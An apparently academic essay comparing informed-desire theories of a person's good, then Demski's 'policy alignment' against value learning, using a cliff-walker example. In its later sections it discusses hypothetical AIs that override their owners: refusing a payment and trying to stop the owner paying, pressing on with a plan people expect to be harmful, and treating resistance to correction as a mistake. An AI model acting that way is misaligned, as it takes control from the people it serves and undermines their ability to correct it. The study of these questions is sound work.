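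The walker would probably be grateful for the lie, which counts in its favour, but the paper is concerned about an AI applying the same reasoning everywhere. Exaggeration can get a patient to keep taking a treatment or a runner to train for a marathon, so a system that considered only results would learn to deceive people routinely for their own good. A defender of CEV can answer that people who understood this would want an honest AI, so CEV would already require honesty. The defender can add that the paper also appeals to what people want on reflection, since it presents its floor as a statement of what they aspire to in an AI. But the paper also argues that accuracy, honesty and predictable rules are useful for almost any goal. The floor has a practical advantage too, because testers can already check a system's accuracy against the facts, while nobody can yet check its conduct against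 the wishes of an idealised humanity.

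## What a fully informed self would want

Some philosophers hold that what is good for someone is what they would want if informed, which is a stronger claim than CEV needs. On this theory, the fall is bad for the walker because the walker would want to avoid it on learning of the cliff. A helper who is right about that informed preference is therefore also right about what is good for the walker. The theory covers only what is good *for* a person, and leaves open whether their informed wants would be kind or fair. In *Moral Realism*, one of the theory's main defences, Railton (1986) accepts that some people might need rather unappetising things to flourish.

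### Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton

Sidgwick's nineteenth-century *Methods of Ethics* started from Thomas Hobbes's view that people call good whatever they desire. This view has trouble with cases where people get what they wanted and are disappointed, or drink champagne they know will disagree with them because they foresee the bad effects without feeling them in advance. Sidgwick therefore identified the desirable with what someone would desire, if they thought they could get it, given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of having it.

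The emotional half of the forecast matters for a walker who has read the notice and would put the chance of a cliff at 0.2 if asked, but keeps walking because the number has no emotional effect on them. This walker's beliefs are already right, so they need to picture the drop rather than have their beliefs corrected.

Sidgwick defined a person's good on the whole more fully as what they would *now* desire and seek if they accurately foresaw, and adequately imagined, all the consequences of everything they could do. He included "now" because conduct can change what people want. Someone might sink into the life of a contented pig and never regret it, but Sidgwick didn't think this proved they had chosen well. He called his definition intelligible and admissible, but so elaborate that it was odd to present it as what people ordinarily mean by a person's good. He thought it closer to common sense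 to define a person's good as what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason, which may take more than information.

Richard Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), tests desires through a process he calls cognitive psychotherapy. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, a person repeatedly confronts a desire with the relevant information, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Nobody may influence the person through prestige, value-laden language, rewards or induced relaxation, because Brandt wants only facts and logic to have an effect. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or arise from it, and Brandt proposes to replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire.

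Brandt requires less information than Sidgwick. His definition of available information, quoted in Velleman (1988), covers the science of the day and publicly accessible evidence. The edge left by last night's landslip presumably qualifies, since anyone who went there could see it. But if the ground had weakened in a way that nobody could then detect, a wish to walk over it would pass Brandt's test and the walker would still fall. According to Gwern's survey of this debate, *Against utilitarianism*, Loeb objects in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) that limiting information to the science of a person's own day makes that person's good implausibly relative.

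Sennett raises a different problem, about desires that information can't change. An alcoholic may lose family, job and friends, understand exactly why, and go on drinking. If no amount of vivid reflection weakens the craving, it is rational by Brandt's definition. Brandt accepts this result for desires that people learned too early and too firmly to lose. He would also have to call a walker's impulse to step off the cliff rational if reflection couldn't weaken it, even if the walker detested it.

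A fully informed drinker may still crave a drink while wishing the craving gone. Railton's version can better handle such cases because it depends on what an informed person would want themselves to want. Railton starts from an actual person, A, and imagines A+, the same person with complete and vivid knowledge of themselves and their surroundings, and with no faults in their reasoning about how to achieve their ends. Something is good for A if it satisfies a want that A+ would want to have if they were in A's actual condition.

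His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would upset his stomach further. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how unappealing Lonnie will find clear liquids. On balance, he would still want Lonnie to want them. Another traveller, Tad, has the same illness but wants clear liquids, drinks them and feels better. Tad may know the standard treatment, or he may just be lucky, like the careless walker who picks a safe path.

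In Railton's account, facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances, rather than Lonnie-Plus's wish, make the liquids good for Lonnie. The same facts explain the wish. Railton compares the wish to an ideally informed person's judgement that an event in a sample of uranium has a one-in-five chance. The physical facts make the chance one in five, and the judgement only reflects them. Similarly, the drop and the walker's wish to live explain why an informed walker would turn back. Imagining the advisor is a way to work out what is good for the person, given these facts.

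### What the advisor wants for the walker

What A+ would want for themselves could be useless to A, so Railton doesn't ask about it. On LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to go to the cinema and ought to look up the times. Their fully informed self already knows the times and has no wish to look them up. The same problem arises for maps, warnings, second opinions and anything else that is useful mainly because people lack information.

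A guard rail is useful for the same reason. When an informed walker imagines being back on the path, believing that the chance of a cliff is 0.0001, they want the rail to be there. While they know about the cliff, they don't need the rail and may resent it for spoiling the view, so it would do them no good if their good were whatever they would want for themselves when informed. With five walkers, one on each path, and a rail across the path that ends at the cliff, four people get home and the fifth has to turn back. The total value is +4, compared with −996 without the rail and 0 if a helper turns everyone back at the gate.

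The rail also shows that a helper needs to extend Railton's formula slightly, because the formula concerns what A+ would want A to want. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) argues that the informed self can't want A to have a desire that would be irrational for A, so there must be some way for A to acquire the desire rationally. This limits the informed self to desires it could support with information it could reliably convey.

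The careless walker could come to want to turn back by rereading the notice. For the walker with the outdated map, turning back would be irrational until someone told them about the landslip, so on Shemmer's view their informed self couldn't reasonably want them to want to turn back before then. The informed self could still want a rail there, or someone to take the walker's arm, because neither depends on the walker's own reasoning. A helper should therefore ask what the informed walker would want to happen to the actual walker, which includes more than what the actual walker should want.

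### Why information should count at all

The philosopher David Enoch has challenged the whole approach. He argues that if a person's wants are what make things good for them, their actual wants should do so, and it is unclear why anyone should first improve the person's knowledge. People change a watch's battery because the watch is meant to show a time that doesn't depend on it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong. So a theorist who improves people's knowledge before asking what they want seems to assume that there is already a right answer about what is good for them, which the improved wants merely detect.

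Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that there are facts to get right, but that they are facts about the options. Someone testing which ice cream they like best should cleanse their palate between flavours so that they taste each one accurately. This doesn't assume that one flavour is better than another. Similarly, someone who desperately wants to marry a high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, wants the marriage as they imagine it. Sobel argues that an informed desire is for the thing as it really is, which gives someone who thinks value depends on desire a reason to prefer informed desires.

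This is a good answer to Enoch, but it is hardly needed in the cliff case, since learning of the cliff only corrects the walker's choice of means. Sobel discusses Donald Hubin's rival view, which relies on what people actually want for its own sake and uses information only to find what would satisfy those desires. A helper who held that view would also stop the walker. The two theories may have different implications for the marriage, where information could change what the person wants for its own sake. Their agreement about the cliff is therefore no evidence that a person's good depends on informed wants rather than on what they already want for its own sake.

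### Comparing whole lives

For choices that shape a life, the theory needs an advisor who knows what each possible life would be like. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable, because some lives can't be appreciated without living them, and living one life may prevent a person from appreciating another. He later illustrated this with first kisses. An advisor who had already experienced several first kisses could not experience the next one the way someone who had never kissed anyone would.

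An advisor who lives each life in turn therefore judges it in light of the ones before. Sobel's alternative is an advisor who forgets each life before starting the next and recovers every memory at the end. But remembering a devout life alongside a hundred worldly ones may be nothing like living it. Recovering all the memories at once might also drive the advisor mad.

*Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) raises the same difficulty. Norlin (1995), in a review of the paper, illustrates it with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness. Most people need a particular kind of personality to appreciate either life. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change personality so readily that they might have no personality left on which to base a preference. Norlin objects that this makes such an advisor hard to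 imagine but doesn't show that one is impossible.

*Against utilitarianism* collects several other replies. Anton Tupa argues that an advisor could assess a life without taking up its point of view. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. A commenter adds that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and some another, the two lives may simply be incomparable. This need not be a bigger problem for the theory than borderline cases of baldness are for a definition of "bald". Another commenter doubts that the problem is so general, and gives the example of Alice, who spends her only day reading a good book, and Bob, who spends his being beaten up by angry baboons. We can see that Alice has the better life without a special advisor.

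The commenter's example doesn't refute Sobel, because he can allow that some comparisons are easy and still deny that anyone could make all of them. But Campbell's reply and the appeal to incomparable lives weaken his conclusion. A theory of a person's good can still be defensible if it ranks many lives but not all, although it then gives less guidance about the choices where people most want it.

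Sobel also argues that a person's point of view changes over time, so their informed selves at twenty, forty and seventy may disagree. Crazy88 and a co-author suggest a parliament in which many informed versions of the person vote and trade, so that no single advisor has to live every life. They offer this only as a way to estimate someone's good, and it is more convincing as an estimate than as a definition. Someone would still have to choose the members, and if most possible lives would drive the person insane, a random selection would produce a mostly insane parliament.

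The walker's choice looks like the choice between Alice's day and Bob's. The walker's informed selves at every age would presumably agree about the fall, and none of them would need to live through it to judge it. But another of Sobel's objections does apply to the cliff case. An advisor who had known every life open to the walker, including the best, might see the walker's actual life as people see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the walker would be better off dead. Such an advisor would not want anyone to grab the walker's arm. A walker who had merely learned about the cliff would have no reason to think this way, so the extra information could lead to a worse verdict.

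Gwern dismisses the worry as treating an ideal judge too much like a human being. This would be a fair answer if any sufficiently capable judge could serve as the advisor. But the theory's appeal comes from the claim that the advisor is still the walker, and a judge without human reactions may not be the walker. Railton has a more promising reply. He warns that giving A so much information may disturb the wants it was supposed to reveal, as measuring instruments can disturb what they measure. A theorist could then discount any contempt that comes only from the contrast with better lives. But this requires an account of how to tell distortion from insight without already assuming what is good for the walker, which Railton says is needed but doesn't provide.

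### The order of learning

Even if an advisor could learn everything, their verdict might depend on what they learned first. For beliefs alone, the order makes no difference to someone who reasons correctly. A walker who has read the notice puts the odds of a cliff at 1 to 4. Suppose they then feel a wind blowing up from ahead, which is three times as likely on the path with the cliff as on a safe one, and hear waves below, which is twice as likely. If the two clues are independent on each kind of path, the walker multiplies the odds by 3 and by 2. The odds become 3 to 4 and then 6 to 4 if the wind comes first, or 2 to 4 and then 6 to 4 if the waves do, so the chance of a cliff is 0.6 in either order.

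What someone wants can depend on the order of their experiences, even if they end up knowing the same facts. Someone choosing between careers in surgery and pottery might try each for a month. After a month of surgery they might be too impatient for pottery, but if they had started with pottery, they might have found surgery unbearably frantic.

Railton acknowledges the difficulty, but he observes that we often know how a small change in belief would alter a desire, as when Lonnie learns what milk would do to him. A series of such changes might take us from A to A+ if their order doesn't affect the result, which he calls a big "if". He also points out that people tend to want more similar things as their beliefs become more alike. So if A+'s beliefs are definite, A+'s desires may be too.

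This tendency doesn't show that the potter and the surgeon would end up agreeing. A safer reply is that something is better for a person only if they would reach that verdict whatever order they learned things in. Learning about the cliff changes the walker's route but not their wish to get home, so they would not want to fall even if they had learned about the sick child or the weather first. Under this rule, the choice between surgery and pottery might have no single answer. Railton allows for several equally good options, but he has in mind one advisor who finds them equally appealing. His account has more difficulty accommodating two advisors who each firmly reject the other's choice.

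### Whether the advisor still speaks for the person

In her other argument, Rosati grants that the advisor could exist but questions its authority. She thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. In Norlin's example, a person makes friends uncomfortable by freely pointing out their faults. An advisor who fully understood this discomfort would have to empathise with the friends, and would presumably want the person to be gentler. But a person without empathy might not care what such an advisor wanted. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate shouldn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would like it.

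Railton's refinement deals with the pie case. A+ has to consider what A should want given A's actual tastes, just as Lonnie-Plus considers how little Lonnie will enjoy clear liquids. An advisor who knew that A hated chocolate would choose something else. The blunt friend is a harder case because the advisor seems to need a capacity for caring that the actual person lacks.

Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to a related part of Rosati's argument by counting people's ideals among their motives. If the blunt person would like to be kinder, an informed self can give weight to that wish even if it rarely affects what they do. This reply works only for people who have such an ideal. If someone has never wanted to be kind, a defender of the theory may have to say that kindness is good for others, and perhaps morally required, but not part of that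 person's own good.

Sobel, who defends informed desires in his later paper, also denies that people feel alienated from goods they don't yet want. Travellers ask locals which restaurants are good, and parents tell children to try a food because they might like it. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that this can explain everything people value for its own sake. In Zhuang's example, David is miserable abroad and doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. If going is good for him because he already loves music, his good depends on his present state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. If going is good for him only because an informed David would love music, it is hard to see how it would benefit him when he feels nothing for music now.

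The strength of the objection depends partly on how long David would take to enjoy the festival. If he would enjoy the music within five minutes, the festival suits him as he is. The objection is much stronger if he would first need ten years of training in harmony. The original walker needs no new capacity, and can recognise their informed self's reason as their own as soon as they see the edge.

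### Experiences that nobody can judge in advance

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul moves the problem from an imaginary advisor to the person who has to choose. She imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and love it, but they say no human can understand what it is like. Their advice is also suspect because they now have the preferences of vampires.

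Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something they couldn't have learned without having it. A small example is tasting durian, a pungent fruit that some people love and others find revolting, for the first time. Before tasting it, she argues, a person can't assign a value to what eating it will be like for them, so they can't choose between durian and pineapple by taste. An experience is personally transformative if it substantially changes someone's point of view or deepest preferences. Paul argues that having a first child can be both, and so can getting a cochlear implant for someone deaf from birth. She recommends that people make such choices based on whether they want to discover who they will become.

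Someone deciding whether to have a child lacks one of the numbers needed to calculate expected utility, and having the child may change how they would assign the others. There could still be a fact about what their informed self would want, even if nobody could work it out beforehand, so this doesn't refute the theory of informed desire. But a helper can't claim to know that fact simply because they have had children themselves.

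Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, thinks Paul asks for too much. A prospective parent lacks only the exact feel of having their own child. They can know a great deal about the costs, the work, what other parents report and what it is like to look after children. They may also care whether they want to give someone life at all, which doesn't depend on how parenthood feels. They could always react differently from everyone else, but refusing to rely on evidence for that reason would lead to general scepticism.

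Friedman also points out that people can rationally prefer not to be mauled by a shark without having tried it. Nobody making that choice takes seriously the possibility that some unusual person would feel ecstasy during the attack. Similarly, the walker has never fallen off a cliff and doesn't know exactly what it would be like, but they know enough to prefer going home.

Her argument shows that a choice about parenthood can be rational, but it gives less reason to be confident that the choice matches what a fully informed self would want. Nearly all the evidence about shark attacks and cliffs supports the same conclusion, whereas parents' reports vary and come from people whom parenthood has already changed. Friedman's parent can reasonably act on incomplete evidence, but someone who wanted to overrule that parent would need much better evidence.

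### How much information is enough

Many of these objections depend on the requirement that a person be fully informed. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments don't apply to every theory of informed desire, only to those that require a person to know everything about their options. He thinks she might accept a theory that required people to know only what they are capable of knowing. Rosati describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Murphy (1999) likewise suggests that a theory with a less demanding condition might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms.

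Other philosophers have proposed such conditions. According to Sobel, Bernard Williams requires only that the person has no false beliefs, and David Lewis requires completely accurate powers of imagination. Removing false beliefs would save the original walker, but by itself it wouldn't help the careful walker who gives up a safe path and lacks a fact without quite believing anything false. Accurate imagination would help the walker to whom the number means nothing, but not the walker whose map is out of date.

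Requiring full information guards against leaving out a fact that matters. Learning about the cliff seems to settle the original case, but a further fact, such as a parachute or a mistaken diagnosis, could change the verdict again. It therefore seems natural to say that someone is informed enough for a choice when no further facts would change what they want to do. This condition doesn't require anyone to hold every fact in mind or live every life.

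This definition is fairly stable when more information wouldn't change the person's basic wants. It is much less stable as a rule for deciding when to stop looking for information, because nobody can be certain that the facts they haven't found would make no difference. Most people compare what more information might be worth with what they would have to give up to get it. With the earlier figures, a walker who puts the chance of a cliff at 0.2 should turn back, which has a value of 0. If they could first find out for certain where the path led, they would have a 0.8 chance of getting home, for an expected value of 0.8, so they should be willing to give up anything less than that to find out. A walker who is 99 per cent sure of the cliff should give up no more than 0.01.

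But the careless walker will do this calculation with the wrong probability. At a probability of 0.0001, walking on seems to be worth 0.8999, and knowing for certain would raise this to 0.9999. So checking the path seems to be worth only 0.1, an eighth of what it is worth given the evidence they already have. If people decide for themselves when they are informed enough, those who have reasoned worst may therefore be the first to stop looking. A helper can correct this in the cliff case by using the better estimate.

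Someone choosing between careers in surgery and pottery, or deciding whether to have a child, has no such correction available. We can work out what more information is worth only if each outcome has a fixed value, and here learning more may change those values. A person deciding whether to have a child might be ready to choose after talking to three parents, unsure again after looking after a baby for a week, and ready to choose the opposite after a month. They could reasonably stop at any of these points, but a helper could not pick one and claim that it shows what the person would really want.

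## The case for acting on the person's own beliefs

Extrapolated volition and theories of informed desire both define what people want by what they would want if their beliefs were corrected. Abram Demski, an AI researcher then at MIRI, argued that a helpful AI should instead use the beliefs people already have. According to his forum post *Policy Alignment* (2018), an AI that pursued exactly what someone valued, but relied on its own beliefs to do so, could still fail to do what that person wanted. Demski's proposal uses people's beliefs about whom to trust as well as their beliefs about paths, so it may not require a helper to let the walker fall, even though it seems to.

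### Two rules for a helpful AI

Demski was criticising value learning, in which an AI infers what a person values and then pursues it using the AI's own beliefs. To state the difference exactly, let *U* be the value the person puts on each way the world could turn out, *P* the person's probabilities and *Q* the AI's. The AI has some evidence, *e*, and must choose an action, *a*. A value-learning AI chooses the action with the highest total for

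Σ *Q*(*s*, given that the AI does *a* on seeing *e*) × *U*(*s*),

where *s* runs over all the ways the world could turn out. Demski's alternative, *policy alignment*, replaces *Q* with *P*:

Σ *P*(*s*, given that the AI does *a* on seeing *e*) × *U*(*s*).

Value learning and policy alignment both use the person's values to calculate expected utility, but they use different beliefs. Under value learning, the AI tries to do what it thinks will turn out best for the person. Policy alignment instead relies on the person's own beliefs, so the AI acts as the person would want it to act.

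The person in this formula is judging a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. Without having seen *e*, they consider what would happen if the AI did *a* whenever it saw *e*. The walker believes that the path is safe, but they may also believe that anyone who has seen a cliff ahead is probably right about it. A helper who weighs only the walker's opinion of the path lets them go on. Under policy alignment, the helper also weighs the walker's opinion of witnesses, so it can act on evidence that the walker has never seen. Demski remarks that an AI using a person's beliefs this way would mostly behave as if it had learned a great deal.

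The formula assumes a perfectly rational person, and no AI can read *P* and *U* directly, so Demski applies the name to any attempt to approximate this ideal. The AI also needs its own beliefs to estimate the person's. Those estimates could be wrong, but he thinks this is less dangerous than value learning, because an AI that knew people would strongly object to a plan would not carry it out.

Policy alignment is appealing partly because it doesn't require the AI to separate a person's beliefs from their values, which can't be done from their choices alone. The other part of its appeal concerns trust. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. They ask of any AI design whether people would have reason to wish it were different. If an AI followed policy alignment perfectly, its owner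 would have no such reason, as they currently see things. A value-learning AI gives its owner a reason whenever its beliefs lead it to do something that looks terrible to them.

### Three disagreements between a person and an AI

Demski's first example is counterfactual mugging. In the version Demski and colleagues describe, Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's choices perfectly, flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the flip, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $10. Under *updateless decision theory*, you should pay anyway, because you should do whatever you would have wanted to commit to before learning how the coin fell.

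In the 2018 post, Demski replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Suppose it is the half-millionth digit, odd counts as heads, and the digit is odd. The person thinks odd and even are equally likely, so they would want an AI that pays. But the AI has had the first million digits in memory since it was switched on. By its own probabilities, paying can only lose $10, so it refuses, and it may try to stop its owner from paying too. It refuses because it knew the digit from the start and the person didn't. Demski makes the AI updateless to rule out the explanation that it reconsidered after learning the result.

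Rohin Shah summarised the post in *Alignment Newsletter #13* (2018) but disagreed with it. He thought the AI was right, because an AI that knows its owner will lose money should prevent the loss. Demski conceded that his example wouldn't persuade anyone who refuses to pay in the ordinary version, and he offered another. Omega puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts that the AI will take only half the money, and $10 if it predicts that the AI will take it all. The AI's memory contains a proof of what Omega does, so the AI already knows how much is in the box and sees no reason to leave half. It takes everything and gets $10. Its owner, who hasn't seen the proof, would have wanted it to take half and get $500.

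One commenter replied that a value-learning AI with a good decision theory would also get the $500 if the proof wasn't among its starting assumptions. Demski answered that this only works if the AI keeps enough other assumptions to understand the problem, and that it is hard to say which ones it should keep. He thinks the natural choice is the assumptions the person starts with.

His next example involves an AI that starts with too little information about our world. A *prior* is the set of probabilities someone has before seeing any evidence. A Solomonoff prior covers every world that a computer program could describe and gives more weight to simpler programs. It contains no information specific to our world, so it might give some strange universe more weight than ours. Omegas in that universe could offer to promote human values there if the AI promotes alien values nearly everywhere else,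 including on Earth. An updateless AI would still care about that universe after finding itself on Earth, because it does what it would have committed to at the start. If the strange universe had ten times the weight of ours, the AI would value a good result there ten times as much as an equally good one on Earth, so it would favor the trade. Demski doesn't find this particular story very probable. Under policy alignment, the AI would accept the deal only if people themselves approved of it.

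In the last example, which involves no strange beings, an AI has a plan that its evidence suggests is very likely to do a lot of good, but people think the plan is very likely to do a lot of harm. The AI must decide before anyone can test who is right. A value-learning AI goes ahead, while one that follows policy alignment doesn't. Demski admits that a value-learning AI might have taken steps to avoid such a standoff, since it would know that people want a say in big decisions about their future. But if the standoff happens anyway, he thinks the AI should drop the plan.

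This example matters most for anyone who finds Omega unconvincing. It also suggests a way to keep an AI *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. A sufficiently confident value-learning AI can always treat people's resistance as a mistake, but an equally confident AI that follows policy alignment could still conclude that people would want it to defer to them. Demski says nothing guarantees this conclusion and suggests building in a bias so that the AI needs a lot of evidence before it decides that people don't want it to be corrigible.

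### The cliff as a counterexample

The standoff has the same structure as the cliff case. The helper plans to stop the walker, the two expect different results, and they have no time to resolve their disagreement. If the AI should drop its plan, it seems the helper should let the walker fall.

We take different sides in the two stories largely because we know the helper is right in only one of them. In the cliff case, we know there is a cliff. Demski doesn't say whether his AI is right, and most readers will suspect that it is wrong, because it presses on with a plan that everyone expects to be disastrous. People who design a helper know as little as those readers. They have to choose its rule before any dispute comes up, so they can't make it a rule to follow the AI only when the AI is right.

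Demski also replies to the complaint that human beliefs are too poor to rely on. People can trust another's judgement above their own. If a person trusts some procedure's beliefs more than their own, or would do so under conditions the AI can check, they would want the AI to use that procedure. A walker can therefore think the path is safe and still want the helper to overrule that opinion.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) defines this kind of trust, which it calls deference, as preferring to make any decision with another person's opinions instead of your own. The paper shows that this is equivalent to always expecting their estimates to be more accurate than yours. The definition allows for experts who aren't certain that they deserve such trust, and it rules out deferring to someone whose opinions you expect to mislead you. A walker who deferred to the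 helper about cliffs would let the helper decide, whatever the stakes, but the walker needs much less trust than this to want the helper to stop them.

### How far the walker must trust a warning

The walker with the outdated map has reasoned well and puts the chance of a cliff at 0.0001, or odds of 1 to 9,999. With the earlier values, walking on stops being worthwhile once the chance reaches 1/1001, or odds of 1 to 1,000. A warning multiplies the odds by however many times likelier it is when there is a cliff than when there is none. To reach the threshold, that multiple must be 9,999/1,000, or almost exactly ten.

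Counting walks gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 walks like this one, the walker expects one to end at a cliff. Suppose a helper always stops people at a cliff but sometimes stops them on safe paths too. Stopping the walker at the cliff makes them 1,000 better off, and each false alarm makes them 1 worse off. The walker should welcome this helper as long as there are fewer than 1,000 false alarms in those 10,000 walks, or about one for every ten safe walks.

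| How many times likelier the warning is with a cliff | Chance of a cliff after the warning | Value of walking on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | +0.9 |
| 10 | 0.001 | About 0 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | −8.9 |
| 2,500 | 0.2 | −199.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | −499.5 |

Suppose a warning is just over ten times more likely if there is a cliff than if there isn't. The walker would still be 99.9 per cent sure that the path is safe after receiving it, but they should want the helper to stop them anyway. The warning would have to be 2,500 times more likely if there is a cliff to bring the walker to the estimate that the notice supports in the original case.

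The walker doesn't have to accept the helper's figures to want the helper to act. The forum post *Local Trust* makes a related point with a bet in which you must choose whether to let Alice decide for you before you hear how confident she is. She is overconfident when she is 75 per cent sure, so you wouldn't adopt her figure, but you still do at least as well on average by letting her decide. Similarly, a walker could believe that people who are 99 per cent sure of a cliff are right only one time in 500, and still want such people to act.

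The walker doesn't have to think that most people are honest, either. Suppose they believe that half of all strangers shout a warning whenever there is a cliff and never otherwise, while the other half are pranksters who shout on one walk in ten, whether or not there is a cliff. They then expect to hear a warning on 55 per cent of walks that end at a cliff and 5 per cent of safe ones. The warning is eleven times as likely when there is a cliff, which is just enough.

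The trust required depends on what the walker could lose. If falling were only ten times as bad as getting home is good, the warning would have to be about 1,000 times more likely if there is a cliff than if there isn't. The trust required also depends on what the helper wants to do. Suppose instead that the walker is 99.99 per cent sure of a sheer drop ahead, while the helper is sure that the fog hides a gentle slope and wants to lead them over. The walker gains 1 if the helper is right and loses 1,000 if not, so they should agree only if the odds of a slope are better than 1,000 to 1. The walker's initial odds are 1 to 9,999, so the helper's evidence would have to be about ten million times more likely if there is a slope than if there is a drop.

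The same walker therefore needs a factor of ten to want a stranger to hold them back, and a factor of ten million to want a stranger to lead them over the edge. This supports Demski, because policy alignment requires more trust when a mistake by the helper would do more harm. A value-learning helper also considers the size of the loss, but it judges the risk by its own confidence. It leads the walker over the edge once it puts the chance of a slope above 1000/1001, and an overconfident helper can easily be that sure.

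These calculations assume that people decide sensibly whom to trust. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who were more confident in an AI's accuracy were much more likely to hand decisions over to it. But when they got evidence about its accuracy, they changed their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, prescribes. An AI that stepped in only when people actually trusted it might therefore have to let them keep making avoidable mistakes for some time after the evidence justified stepping in.

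### Walkers who trust no warning

Demski's reply fails for a walker who thinks that all warnings are lies. If they mean that people are equally likely to shout about a cliff whether or not there is one, warnings don't change the walker's odds, however many people shout, and walking on is still worth +0.9. If they mean that people warn of cliffs only where there are none, a warning proves to them that the path is safe.

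Demski concedes that a person may easily be wrong about what to trust. He thinks an AI could do a little better than take that trust at face value, but perhaps not in a way that solves the underlying problem.

However, the outcome depends on what the walker distrusts. Under policy alignment, the walker judges a rule about the helper's evidence, not about the helper's words. A walker who thinks every warning is a lie could still agree that a helper who had really seen a cliff should stop them, even though they don't believe anyone has seen one. By Demski's formula, a helper who *has* seen it should stop this walker. Under the rule, the helper lets the walker fall only if the walker distrusts the evidence itself. For example, the helper might be relying on the notice, while the walker thinks landowners put up such notices to keep people out.

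This solution is harder for an AI to use, because its evidence may be a long stream of sensor readings that walkers have no opinion about. Demski suggests that the AI would need to describe its policy compactly. He isn't satisfied with this answer, because people might still not understand a compact description, and it is unclear what would count as a correct one. "Stop me when you have seen a cliff" and "stop me when these ten million numbers come in" might describe the same behaviour, but a walker might approve only of the first.

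The careless walker raises a different problem, because they might ignore a shout just as they ignored what the notice implied. The formula doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a perfectly rational person. Demski accepts that real people's probabilities are probably incoherent, and that an AI would have to work out which parts are irrational and which are real. The AI would presumably discard the walker's mistaken inference, arrive at 0.2 and stop them. It would then be using the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the walker would only have to trust whoever wrote the notice.

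This kind of repair doesn't help a person who is consistent but starts from the view that every notice, map and witness is part of a plot. Demski later proposed that an AI should use the prior people would endorse on reflection, rather than one it could extract from their behaviour or brains. That would save the suspicious walker if they would reject the suspicion on reflection. But it brings policy alignment much closer to extrapolated volition, since the AI must work out what the walker would think after reflecting.

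### The winning lottery ticket

Shah's best-known objection to the proposal, made in the comments on Demski's post, is about a lottery. He imagined an AI that knows the winning numbers, but whose owner doesn't realize this and so wouldn't want it to buy a ticket. Shah thought the AI should buy one anyway, ideally after explaining why, but without explaining if the reasons were too complicated to convey.

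Demski replied that whether the AI buys the ticket depends on what the owner thinks of the AI's beliefs about lotteries. If the owner thinks they are well calibrated, so that events to which the AI gives a 90 per cent chance happen about 90 per cent of the time, the owner will like the policy of buying a ticket whenever the AI is sure, and the AI will buy it. If the owner thinks the AI is often wrong about lotteries, they have no reason to want the ticket. Demski added that it makes no sense for people to build an AI that acts in ways they have good reason to think unreliable.

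With a $1 ticket, a $1 million prize and a one-in-ten-million chance of winning, buying loses 90 cents on average. As in the cliff case, the owner should want the AI to buy the ticket if the AI's certainty makes a win more than about ten times as likely. Someone who thought there was even a small chance that the AI knew the numbers would want the ticket, so the rules disagree only about an owner with almost no trust in the AI.

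Later in the exchange, Demski considered an AI that had true beliefs as if by magic. He said people would have no reason to trust it and might reasonably decide that it was overconfident and shut it down. If it had good grounds for its beliefs and could explain them in a way people understood, it would be aligned in his sense. Shah objected that this seemed to forbid an AI from buying the winning ticket if it had no chance to explain how it knew the numbers. He would be happy with the magical AI if someone could build it, even if it couldn't explain its beliefs, but he generally agreed with Demski's aim for practical reasons.

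Shah and Demski seem to disagree about what "aligned" should describe. Shah would call an AI aligned if it did what was best by a person's values, and Demski would call it aligned if people had good reason to trust it to act for them. A walker who survives because a silent stranger held them back will care about the result, but someone deciding which strangers to let near the path can't know the results yet, so they need grounds for trust.

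### Doing better than people without manipulating them

If an AI must go by people's beliefs, it is hard to see how it could do more for them than they could do for themselves. In his newsletter, Shah wrote that Demski's argument favours copying what people do over working out what they value, though he called this description a strawman. Another commenter wrote "I REALLY don't want that" about an AI that does what its owner would prefer. The commenter argued that the whole point of a smarter helper is that it can find outcomes its owner couldn't foresee.

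Demski answered that the AI could still search through far more plans than a person could, and judge them by that person's beliefs and values. His example was a manager who writes out everyday work problems in a formal language and trusts a planning program to solve them. The AI would run the program and report the answers. If the manager suspected that the program solved problems as stated but caused new ones, the AI wouldn't use it.

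One commenter doubted that this works even for the trusted program. The manager would approve of an action described as "tell me the right answer", but the AI has to produce a particular string of words, and the manager may think that string is very unlikely to be right. The walker on the footpaths might approve of "put me on the safest path" but refuse "put me on the fourth path from the left", even though both describe the same action. If the AI may use the general description, it could also use "do the right thing", and then policy alignment no longer restrains it. Demski said he would try to write up a proof that the AI can do what he thinks it can.

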